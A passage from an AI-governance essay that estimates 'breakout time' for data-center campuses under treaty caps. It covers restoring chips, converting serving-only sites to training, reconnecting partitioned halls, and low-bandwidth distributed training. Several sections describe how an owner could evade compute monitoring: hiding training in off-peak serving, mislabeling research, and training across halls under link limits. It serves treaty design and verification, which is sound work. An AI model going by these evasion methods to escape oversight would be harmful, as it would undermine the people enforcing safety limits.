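A rack can't contribute to the run until it has chips, a link to the fabric, power and cooling, and technicians have tested it. Different crews can do much of this work at the same time, so *R* is roughly the time the slowest step takes, plus the time for any work that has to wait for that step, which usually includes final testing.

Suppose that reinstalling the chips takes 60 days, reconnecting the fabric takes 20 and restarting the cooling takes 15. If an agreement increases the time needed to reconnect the fabric to 40 days, the breakout time stays at 127 days, because reinstalling the chips still takes 60. If the agreement instead requires the owner to store the chips further away, so that reinstalling them takes 90 days, *R* rises to 90 and the breakout time rises to about 140 days.

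The slowest step can depend on what the violator has prepared. *Coming Up Short* notes that for Iran's centrifuges, it could be manufacturing or even the supply of raw materials once any stockpile is gone. A campus owner could buy spare switches, hire technicians and rehearse the work before the first forbidden act. If the agreement allows those preparations, they happen before the clock starts, so the time they take does not count towards *R*.

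A step also has to be necessary to count toward breakout time. North Korea did not need to rebuild its demolished cooling tower, because engineers ran a pipe to another building instead. Similarly, the owner of a campus short of chillers might operate its racks at lower power and accept a slower run rather than wait for new equipment.

Lengthening a step that isn't the slowest can still help, because estimates of restoration times can be badly wrong. If the chips in the example came back in 20 days, the 40 days for the fabric would matter. The longer fabric step is therefore insurance against a bad estimate, but drafters should not count it as added breakout time.

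### Short runs and long runs

Published estimates of how long developers train their largest models support a value of *C* around 100. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong writes that outside estimates usually put the biggest runs at three to four months. An Epoch AI comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* put large runs at up to 90 days, with Meta's Llama 3, a 2024 model, as the example. Epoch also finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If runs had kept growing at that rate since Llama 3, they would now last more than six months, so either the growth has slowed or the outside estimates are too low.

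Epoch AI also expects training runs to last no more than about nine months. A developer commits to the chips and methods available when a run starts, so past a certain length it would do better to start later with improved ones. If progress multiplies what a day of training achieves by *g* each year, the best length for a run is 1/ln *g* years. Epoch's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold each year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, which makes *g* about 4 and the best length 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in these rates, Epoch's range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

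An agreement that slowed this progress would raise the ceiling on run length. With *g* at 1.5, the best length would be about 900 days. Under a long freeze, a patient developer might consider the 1,000-day run on a tenth of a campus, even though it looks absurd today.

A large campus could train many important models in far less than 100 days. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including the later stages of training (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that this refers to most of the models released that year, so the very largest may have used more.

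Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week. At that speed per chip, Abilene's 1,019,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just over a day. Chips are usually less efficient when so many work together, so three days is a more cautious estimate.

A three-day run would end long before a 60-day restoration did. In such cases the breakout time is the *t* that solves

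*f t* + (1 − *f*) *t*² / (2*R*) = *C*.

The table gives the number of days to a finished run for three values of *C*, with *f* = 0.1 and *R* = 60.

| Size of run (*C*) | Intact campus | Train while restoring | Restore first, then train | Never restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 | 14 | 63 | 30 |
| 100 days | 100 | 127 | 160 | 1,000 |
| 270 days (nine months) | 270 | 297 | 330 | 2,700 |

For the nine-month run, the limit hardly slows an owner who has decided to break it. The two-month restoration adds 10% to an already long wait, and nearly all the breakout time comes from the size of the run.

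The limit makes the three-day run take almost five times as long, but that is still only two weeks. Under a cap that applies only to sites, the owner could also legally finish the run in 30 days on a tenth of the campus, without restoring anything. A facility cap is therefore a weak restraint on models of this size. It is much more effective against runs that need a whole campus for months.

Matching the Iran deal's one-year goal would be hard. By the same equation, restoration would have to last about 940 days for the 100-day run to take a year.

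### Detection plus response

Whether 127 days is enough depends on what other governments can do in that time. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet that Olli Heinonen wrote shortly before the 2015 deal, divides nuclear breakout time into detection time and "action time", the time needed to bring Iran back into compliance. The same division gives a test for a campus:

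detection time + response time < breakout time.

This is the earlier condition on warning time, rearranged. If the left side is larger, the violator finishes the run before anyone can stop it.

Heinonen's figures show how much of the time procedure can take up. If Iran broke the deal openly, he expected the IAEA to notice within two weeks at worst, and its board to take formal action a week or two later. If Iran hid the violation, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which laboratories check for traces of enriched uranium. The first results would take at least two months, and a second set of samples and Iran's explanations would add at least another month. He thought this would leave only three or four months to act, and that a dispute over what counted as a breach could take many more months.

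The delays at a campus could be quite different, because inspectors would be checking racks rather than uranium dust. But if they were the same, an open violation would use up about 30 of the 127 days in the main example, leaving 97 for a response, while a hidden one would use up about 90 and leave 37. For the three-day run, the model would be ready on day 14, about when Heinonen's inspectors would be reporting an open violation and before their board had met.

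Gan applies nearly the same test to a pause in AI development, but there the deadline is when the trailing country, advancing in secret, catches up with the leader. At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months. If the pause is due to end before the leader could respond, the test uses the time left in the pause instead of the leader's response time, because the leader will restart then anyway.

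The test can also fail by a very wide margin. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause progress in AI software while they keep building computing capacity. Forethought worries about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. It calculates that an explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks by 2033, because there would be a hundred times as much computing power. This estimate rests on a rough assumption that ten times the computing power makes the process five times faster. If the estimate is anywhere near right, detection that takes several days might come too late.

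Forethought adds that a violator could copy its model and methods elsewhere before anyone destroyed its data centers. This makes the deadline stricter than the nuclear one, because after Iran had made enough uranium for a bomb, other governments might still find the uranium and bomb or seize it.

### Where the comparison with uranium holds

Breakout time for a campus is calculated in almost the same way as for uranium enrichment. A known number of machines works at a known speed, and the work done is capacity multiplied by time. In both cases, a violator gains by starting immediately and adding machines along the way, as Iran does in the month-by-month model in *Coming Up Short*.

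Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that both industries also need large investments, make products with safe and harmful uses, and rely on inputs whose quality can be measured, such as by the enrichment level of uranium or the operations a chip performs per watt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stresses that each industry depends on a hard-to-produce input that governments could regulate.

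The comparison with uranium fails because nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous. The figure of 25 kg of uranium for a bomb is partly a convention, but the physics of a chain reaction keeps it from being off by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they put their ban at 10<sup>24</sup> operations because they judged from existing models that this was safe with the algorithms of mid-2025. That is about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at the time, which took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

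The amount of computing needed can also change. Finke points out that limiting computing power would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that dangerous capabilities may need less computing over time, and ask at what threshold each enforcement method would stop working.

Recent data show how quickly models can improve. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives figures for OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February.

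It is unclear how much of this comes from using chips better and how much from using more of them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR commenter who thinks efficiency gains explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. gw's more mundane explanation for the loss figures is that OpenAI solved problems that had held up larger runs, then applied two years of accumulated research and more computing power. On either account, some of the improvement came from research, so a given model now takes less computing power.

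An agreement could instead define the forbidden run by its loss, which Pachocki proposes as a shared measure for safety standards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems. It would also be awkward to use in a breakout calculation, because inspectors can count racks but would need access to the model to measure its loss.

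*AI breakout time* identifies another difference from uranium enrichment. Each advance in AI helps researchers make the next one, whereas enriching half of a bomb's uranium does not speed up the enrichment of the other half, so the enrichment formulas include no such effect. The chips that a campus keeps under an agreement can run existing models, which can help find better training methods. The permitted tenth of a campus could thus reduce *C* while the agreement is in force, without starting a forbidden run.

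*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In response to critics who say the two fields are too different, Hatz argues that nuclear concepts can be useful even where the fields differ, because they help people describe the differences precisely. Breakout time seems a good example. For a campus, it is the time needed to complete a training run of a stated size, which is the time to a dangerous model only if someone can say how large a run that model needs. Two governments could agree on exactly what hardware a campus like Abilene holds and still disagree about whether breakout would take 14 days or 127, because they assume different run sizes.

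## How fast could a grandfathered campus resume full-scale training?

The 60-day restoration in the examples above assumed that crews had to reinstall hardware. At a grandfathered campus the hardware is already in place, so the owner only has to change what the chips are running. How long that takes depends on what the exemption allowed.

### An exemption with no limit on use

If a facility cap applies only to new sites, a campus like Abilene may keep training at full scale, so there is no breakout time to estimate.

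Such a cap might still be worth having, because it would stop anyone from building a larger campus. But it would not limit the models that existing campuses can train, and it would reward whoever built the most before the signing. Scher and colleagues point to two older arms treaties that instead required cuts to existing weapons. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each.

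### An exemption that limits the size of a run

An agreement could instead freeze the campus at its present size and let it train, as long as no run exceeds a set number of operations. To break the limit, the owner would only have to let a run continue past it or enter a larger number in the run's settings. Permitted runs use the same network fabric, storage and software as forbidden ones, and they keep the engineers in practice. Restoration time is therefore zero, and the breakout time is the length of the run.

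A large campus would also reach a low limit quickly. At the speeds estimated earlier for Abilene, the whole campus would take 17 to 43 minutes to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues set their ban. To an inspector watching the start of a forbidden run, it would look like a permitted one.

A high limit has a different problem, which is that the clock starts late. If the agreement allows runs of up to 90 days of full-campus work and the dangerous run takes 100, the owner can do the first 90 days legally. Breakout then takes ten days. The owner might also stop at the limit, save the model and start a "new" run from the saved copy, so the limit has to count all the computing that has gone into a model. (Scher and colleagues set a lower limit, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for further training of models that predate the agreement, but drafters would still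 have to decide whether several such runs count together.)

Approval in advance helps with both problems. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the owner would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of total operations before any run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Starting an unapproved run would be a breach in itself. Lying about a run's intended length would also be a breach, though harder to catch. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from the same institute, treated 30 days of silence from the inspecting agency as approval unless the agency asked for more time. The newer wording is safer because an overworked agency can't approve a run by failing to respond.

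### An exemption for serving only

The strictest of these exemptions lets a campus keep its hardware only for serving, also called inference, which means running existing models for users. A campus could start under this limit or convert to it later. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests a similar rule for a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power for inference.

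To return to full-scale training, the owner would have to take customers off the chips, set up the machines for training, bring in data, and run one job across the whole campus. No operator seems to have published how long this takes at a gigawatt site, but some operators do this on a smaller scale every day.

*Aryl* (2022) describes a system for lending idle serving machines to training jobs overnight and taking them back when customers return. The system grew out of experience with clusters that had roughly 10,000 GPUs for training and even more for serving. At the time, serving clusters usually had much weaker chips, so a company could not have turned one into a good training cluster. A grandfathered campus would not have this limitation because it was built for training.

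*Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) reports that the AI video company Runway takes 20 to 60 minutes to move a machine between its serving and research clusters. The move takes that long because software has to clear the machine's work, remove the machine from one cluster and set it up again in the other. Runway keeps the clusters separate partly so that a runaway research job can't take down the service for customers. If both kinds of work shared one cluster, the move would only be a scheduling decision.

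These figures give a rough estimate of how long the move would take at Abilene. If its 400,000 accelerators sit in machines of eight, there are 50,000 machines to move. If the owner's software can move 1,000 machines at once and each batch takes an hour, the move would take 50 hours, or about two days. Both the machine size and the batch size are assumptions. An owner who planned ahead could put all the machines in one cluster and skip this step.

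Loading training data probably wouldn't delay a restart for long. A text collection of 50 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), stored at four bytes each, takes up 200 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second would transfer that in under five hours. Video would take longer. The campus would also need fast storage for the saved copies of a model in training, and an agreement could require the owner to remove that storage.

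The time needed for testing is harder to estimate. Many separate groups of chips can serve a model, each handling its own customers, so a serving campus may go for years without using its network fabric at full load. Bad cables and weak chips would turn up when the first big job started. Testing might take a few days at a campus that trained recently and several weeks at one that didn't, but these are guesses.

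The closest thing to a full-size example is Colossus 1, a SpaceX campus with over 220,000 GPUs. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over all of the site's capacity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes Anthropic as saying it would have access within the month and use the chips to serve Claude subscribers. Epoch AI assumes on that basis that Anthropic was using the site by June 1. If Anthropic kept to its schedule, the whole campus changed its user and its purpose in under four weeks.

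That was a change from training to serving, which is easier than the reverse. Switching Colossus 1 back to training might not be worthwhile. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reported that the site's mix of chip types made it a poor place to train Grok, SpaceX's own model. In a large training run, fast chips often have to wait for slow ones. Abilene also has two models of chip, but they are closely related.

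The table applies the earlier equations to these estimates, with *f* = 0 for a serving-only campus because no part of it may be used for training. The last two columns give the breakout time in days.

| What the exemption allows | What the owner must change | Restoration time (estimate) | Three-day run | 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs up to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | A setting in the training job | None | 3 | 100 |
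| Serving only, in one shared cluster with training data on site | Customers off, training job on | 1 day | 3.5 | 100.5 |
| Serving only, in a separate cluster | The same, plus setting up and testing each machine | 7 days | 6.5 | 103.5 |
| Serving only, with no training data and a long-untested fabric | The same, plus data, storage and repairs | 30 days | 13 | 115 |

The figures in the last row may be too low, because missing storage could prevent any training until the end of the 30 days. In that case the two runs would take 33 and 130 days. Even so, a serving-only rule adds at most a month to a run that already takes more than three months, and possibly as little as half a day.

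An owner who wanted to avoid attention could also train more slowly. At Runway, demand at its lowest can be less than half the peak. If demand at a campus followed the same pattern, its owner could secretly train on half the chips for half of each day without turning customers away. Training would then run at a quarter of full speed, so the three-day run would take 12 days and the 100-day run would take 400.

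### Accounting for what the chips do

None of these violations involves a truck, a crane or a new cable. A satellite would photograph the same buildings and chillers before and after. Other parties would have to learn of the breach from what the chips were doing, which means records kept by the operator, inspectors with access to them, or sensors. (In a laboratory test by Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a monitor of a GPU's electric current caught training hidden among serving after a median of three seconds.)

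*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for such records. AI companies would log every job, including its type, its user, the kind and number of chip-hours used, and the model or data involved. Each company would convert the hours to a common unit, and AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The company would publish each category's share of computing power, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example of a company today, 64% of computing power goes to research that improves capabilities and 19% to serving customers.

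Larsen and Dean (2026) designed their proposal for a limit on shares, not for a facility cap, but a serving-only exemption needs the same records, with the permitted share of training set to zero. In the version on their blog, they estimate that holding capabilities research to 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They add that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

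Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method is "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about computing done outside the company's own logged systems and about capabilities research labeled as something else, either of which could happen without an outright lie. They think that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even against a company trying to deceive them.

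Suppose this means that 6% of a campus could train unnoticed. A run that takes the full campus 100 days would then take more than four and a half years, which is hardly a threat, but the three-day run would take 50 days. An error of 6% is therefore acceptable for guarding against the largest runs but too large for guarding against small ones. A facility cap has the same limitation for the same reason.

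Reporting every two weeks would also be too slow to catch a three-day run before it finished. A run of that length on the whole campus would use 21% of the period's chip-hours, so an accurate log would show it, but the owner might have had the finished model for 11 days by the time the period closed. Inspectors would need to see the log as jobs start. The delay matters much less for a 100-day run, since a first report after two weeks, plus some time for the audit, would still leave nearly three months of the run.

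Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors have to check both that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports and that there are no other chips. The second check is fairly easy at a declared campus, at least compared with searching a whole country.

The first is hard because serving and training overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a training program adjusts it according to the results. The attempts are inference, so a campus licensed only for serving could produce them in bulk and send them to another site, where fewer chips would do the adjusting. Dean and Larsen address this by separating a company's internal inference from the service it sells, and by recording which customer conversations feed back into training. A serving-only exemption without these distinctions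 would permit part of the training it was meant to stop.

### Why the MIRI draft keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues would leave large data centers in place and in private hands, though they acknowledge the objection that this may make breakout too quick. They write that rebuilding might take "a decade or more" if governments instead decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them. A violator would first have to learn to make chips, which is slow and hard to hide.

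The decade estimate is a judgement with no calculation behind it. It depends on closing the factories as well as destroying the chips, and it assumes that algorithms do not improve. Even so, the contrast with the table above is enormous, and the authors do not deny it.

They would let countries keep running the chips because existing models are very useful and because they believe inspectors can verify what the chips are doing. They compare this to the IAEA's safeguards, under which countries without nuclear weapons may have nuclear material if inspectors can confirm that its use is peaceful. Being allowed to run chips also gives countries a reason to join. They doubt that a longer breakout time clearly justifies switching everything off, and rely instead on early detection and on governments' willingness to enforce the agreement.

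Their notes on Article V, which gathers chips into declared facilities, say that concentrated chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. A government that expects to lose its campus soon after it cheats has less reason to try. Most of the precedents they cite made weapons easier to count and inspect. The naval powers exchanged lists of their ships in 1922, and START I prohibited keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites, where inspectors might have confused them with space-launch rockets. These treaties support the case for declaring and gathering chips, but they don't show how much time doing so would gain.

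The authors' reply seems reasonable for a run of 100 days, because inspectors who noticed within a week would leave other governments about three months to respond. It is much less convincing for a run that ends in three days, or for one that crosses the draft's own limit within an hour. No government could respond that fast, so the monitoring would have to *prevent* the run, for example with a lock on the chips that blocks unapproved jobs. Scher and colleagues think locks able to withstand a capable state need another two to five years of development, though weaker ones might be ready in months.

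Until then, the serving-only exemption may not be available at all. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), December 2026), a survey by a non-specialist, concludes that the tools for checking workloads are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down, which is also the draft's fallback. A campus that is switched off would take somewhat longer to restore, since its owner would have to restart the cooling and replace whatever failed during the restart. It would also be much easier to monitor, because any sustained use of power would be suspicious. But the main reason to keep the chips was to serve customers, and a campus that is switched off can't do that.

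## How fast could a partitioned campus be reconnected?

At a partitioned campus, the halls may serve customers or even train models, as long as no training run spans more than one hall. In theory, inspectors need to know less about what the chips are doing, because they can check the connections between halls instead. The restoration time depends on how quickly the owner can reconnect the halls, and on whether joint training needs those connections at all.

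### The layers of the fabric

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the network Meta built to connect over 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Switches connect the GPUs in a rack, the racks in a zone, the zones in a building, and the buildings to each other. Longer links are slower, and there are fewer of them. The links between zones or buildings can carry only about a third of what the GPUs could send at once (a ratio of 1 to 2.8).

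Some companies also connect whole campuses. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles apart according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes them as a network of sites supporting a single job.

| Layer | What it connects | Delay relative to a link inside a rack (Meta) | Partition between buildings |
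|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | Accelerators in one rack | 1 | Leaves it |
| Zone | Racks in one part of a building | 7 | Leaves it |
| Building | Zones in one building | 15 | Leaves it |
| Campus | Neighboring buildings | 30 | Cuts it |
| Wide area | Distant sites | Higher | Must limit it too |

The last row matters because two halls with fast connections to the outside world could exchange data that way.

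Engineers plan a training job around these layers, putting the exchanges with the most data on the fastest links (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, in *Agora*). Chips that split the arithmetic of a single model layer exchange data constantly, so they sit in the same server. Chips that hold successive model layers can be further apart. A large cluster also trains many copies of the model at once, each on different data. At the end of each step, the copies exchange gradients, which are corrections to the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) calculated from that data.

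Meta keeps each copy of the model within one zone or building, so only gradients pass between buildings. A partition between buildings therefore cuts the links that training needs least.

### From switch settings to separate owners

Nobody seems to have published a record of disconnecting and reconnecting the halls of a gigawatt campus. The estimates here combine Meta's restart times with assumptions about cables, parts and crews.

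The mildest partition is a change of settings in the network switches. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest equipment with a physical switch between a slow and a fast mode. They note that governments could easily lift such a limit if training became safe, but a country could also easily break it if its leadership or priorities changed.

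Once the settings are restored, the owner has to restart the job, which at Meta takes up to ten minutes for about 100,000 GPUs. Setting up the connections takes about 200 seconds of that, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. If that trend continued, setting up the connections for Abilene's 400,000 accelerators would take around 23 minutes. Some links would probably have developed faults while idle, so a day seems a reasonable estimate for the whole process.

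If technicians have unplugged the cables, the time to reconnect the campus depends on how many there are. Suppose each of the 50,000 accelerators in a building can send 400 gigabits per second into the fabric, and Abilene has the same ratio of 2.8 as Meta. Each building then has about 8,900 links of 800 gigabits per second to the others, and the campus has about 36,000. At three minutes per link, plugging them back in would take 1,800 hours of work. Fifty technicians at a time, working in shifts around the clock, would finish in a day and a half. Cleaning connectors and tracing faults might take the rest of the week.

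A stricter agreement could require removing the switches and the optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light. There would be about 71,000 modules and, at 64 ports per switch, 1,100 switches. If they were stored on site, reinstalling them might take three weeks. If the agreement required destroying them, the slowest step would be delivery of new ones, which might take four months. That figure is a guess and could be far off in either direction, depending on suppliers' stocks and whether the owner could take parts from another site.

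The agreement could also require the owner to dig up the fiber and its ducts. Replacing them might take months, but the owner could instead lay cable on the ground between neighboring buildings. A large company would probably have little trouble buying the fiber. TechInformed reported that Microsoft had added 120,000 miles of fiber to its AI network in a year.

Finally, the halls could have separate owners, power supplies and control systems. Halls with separate power can still train together while all the supplies are on, though someone could shut down one hall without the others. Merging the control systems might take a few days. Separate ownership would slow a company that had to negotiate with its neighbors, but it would slow a government much less if that government could order them all to cooperate. Commercial deals can also be quick, as Anthropic's was for Colossus 1.

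| What the partition changes | Slowest step in restoring the full fabric | Full fabric (estimate) | Enough links for one run (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch settings | Testing idle links | 1 day | Hours |
| Cables unplugged | Plugging in and testing | 1 week | 1 day |
| Switches and optics stored on site | Reinstalling and recabling | 3 weeks | 2 days |
| Switches and optics destroyed | Delivery | 4 months | A few days, from spare parts |
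| Fiber and ducts removed | Digging and laying fiber | 1 to 3 months | 1 week, with cable on the ground |
| Separate owners, power and control | Agreement between owners, or a government order | Days to months | The same |

The times in the last column are much shorter because a single training run needs only a small part of the fabric. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calculates the link speeds needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers, with one second of computing per step. Ordinary training needs 183 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 90% of the time.

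The requirement rises with the size of the model and falls with the length of the step. A model with 2 trillion parameters and 20-second steps, both figures that appear in Meta's account, would need

183 × 400 / 20 = 3,660 gigabits per second.

That is five links per building. If the eight buildings formed a ring, the campus would need 40 links out of its original 36,000. The training software would have to combine the gradients inside each building before sending them, and real networks perform worse than simulated ones. But even if the estimate is ten times too low, one technician could plug in the required 400 links in 20 hours.

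The parts needed to reconnect the halls would probably already be on site. Faulty switches and cables caused 5.3% of the unexpected interruptions in a Meta job on 32,000 GPUs, so any large campus needs spares. Forty links use only 80 optical modules. A partition that removes 99% of the links between halls may therefore add almost nothing to the restoration time.

### Training without the fabric

A more serious objection is that the halls might train together without reconnection. In ordinary training, all copies of the model exchange gradients at every step. In DiLoCo, the best-known method of low-communication training, each group of chips trains its own copy for many steps before the groups combine their changes. The version that Douillard and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind sends one twenty-fourth of the model at each step, and the chips keep computing during the transfer. For the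 5-billion-parameter example, this reduces the required link speed from 183 gigabits per second to 3, or to 0.75 with coarser rounding of the numbers.

They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread across the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the chips in one place, while ordinary training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. They call this comparison somewhat contrived because nobody had reserved extra network capacity for the ordinary run.

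The new method also produced models about as good as those from ordinary training. At 9 billion parameters, its model averaged 68.0 on text tests, compared with 67.8 for ordinary training, but 55.3 on image tests, compared with 56.2.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example here, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections. Participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, joined and left freely. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text in a normal data center. It did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show that the method can produce a frontier model. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations,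 about 1/200 of the 10<sup>26</sup> used to train a large recent model.

Other results show larger losses. Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model for 40 days, mostly on consumer GPUs, using a system designed for links of just 0.2 gigabits per second. Per unit of computing power, the run processed text at 63% of the rate of a centralized run.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a run across three supercomputers that lost only 6% to communication but produced a worse model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a centralized run. This was a proof of concept with one small model, but it shows that a model can learn less from the same work even when the chips stay busy.

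Low-communication training may degrade larger models less. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research by Charles and colleagues in which DiLoCo-style methods became more effective as models grew, and in some settings beat ordinary training. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a low-communication system for models with over 100 billion parameters.

Frequent failures also give developers a reason to loosen the links between halls, even if they aren't trying to evade a cap. With 100,000 GPUs, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes. If every failure stops the whole job for ten minutes, training makes progress only 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues raise this to 80% by letting the unaffected copies of the model continue, although their method still exchanges gradients at every step.

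Douillard and colleagues simulated 300,000 chips that each fail about once a year. Ordinary training spent 80% of the cluster's time on useful work, even when it could continue on the remaining chips after a failure, compared with 96% for training split across eight loosely connected groups. At a campus the size of Abilene, fewer stoppages might make up for much of the time lost to slower links.

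### Why reinforcement learning tolerates slow links

Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating text as the model attempts each task many times. A chip that generates these attempts needs a recent copy of the model but doesn't need to exchange gradients with other chips. It sends back only the text and a few accompanying numbers, which take up very little space.

*TensorHub* (2026) tests this arrangement with a 9-billion-parameter model. Sixteen GPUs in one data center adjusted the model, while eight in another generated the attempts. Only one copy of the updated model had to cross between the sites, because the other machines at the second site could then copy it locally. This made the system nearly as fast as one with all its chips in one place, and a full training step took 60 seconds.

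A frontier model takes longer to send. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 4 terabytes, which a 25-gigabit-per-second link transfers in about 21 minutes. That delay may be acceptable if the training method can use attempts generated by a slightly outdated model.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that training has changed from a single job into a range of workloads, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. Both of these consist largely of running a model. A partition does little to slow them, even if it slows the initial training on huge amounts of text effectively.

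### What reconnection adds to breakout time

Suppose joint training over slow links is 80% as efficient as training on the intact campus. The 80% is a guess between the consumer-GPU run's 63% and the near-parity that Google DeepMind reports. A run that would take 100 days on the intact campus then takes 100/0.8 = 125 days without any reconnection.

The table compares this with a campus whose halls cannot train together until the fabric is restored, so the owner starts with one building out of eight. Halls are assumed to rejoin the run at a steady rate, except in the four-month case, where none rejoin until the parts arrive. All figures are in days.

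| Time to restore the links | Three-day run, one hall at first | 100-day run, one hall at first | Three-day run, all halls at 80% | 100-day run, all halls at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 100 | 3.1 | 100 |
| 7 | 6 | 103 | 3.5 | 101 |
| 21 | 9 | 109 | 3.7 | 102 |
| 120 | 24 | 205 | 3.8 | 124 |
| Never restored | 24 | 800 | 3.8 | 125 |

Destroying the switches and optics roughly doubles the breakout time for a long run if joint training needs the fabric. Otherwise, it adds at most 25 days, and less than one day for a three-day run.

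### Limits on link speed

An agreement could limit how fast data may move between halls. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets inspectors restrict bandwidth and latency between chips to distinguish permitted serving from prohibited training. It also counts separate chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to perform workloads together. The authors chose that threshold because internet connections outside data centers are slower, so the rule would not catch ordinary people.

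The draft uses this definition to find clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents that should be monitored, not to judge whether a partition is adequate. Under its first test, halls in the same building are one cluster even if no cable connects them. A facility cap that accepts partitioning would have to drop that test or define "the same place" narrowly.

A limit of 25 gigabits per second between halls would stop ordinary joint training. Training the 2-trillion-parameter model across halls would require about 37 minutes of gradient exchange for every 20 seconds of computing, so the owner would do better to train in one hall.

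Low-communication training would probably fit under the limit. Lidin and colleagues send only 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, which averages 0.22 bits per parameter. For a model of 2 trillion parameters, that is about 440 gigabits from each hall. If the halls exchanged data every 30 steps, or ten minutes, each would need to receive about 5 gigabits per second from the other seven combined. Nobody has shown that such heavy compression works for a model this large, but the limit is five times the required rate, which leaves room for less compression.

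The draft's third test would still cover this, since halls that train together are performing a workload together at any speed. But inspectors would then need to know what the chips are doing, which partition had seemed to make unnecessary.

A much lower limit might work without that knowledge. Scher and Thiergart consider groups of 128 H100 chips and a model of 405 billion parameters. Ordinary training needs 131 gigabytes per second into and out of each group. They estimate that low-communication methods could cut this by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 megabytes per second. Serving text to users needs 0.085 megabytes per second. They therefore suggest a limit of 0.125 megabytes per second (one megabit), which would leave enough for serving and make joint training about 100 times slower. Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so the fast connection would have to open occasionally,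 perhaps once every 48 hours.

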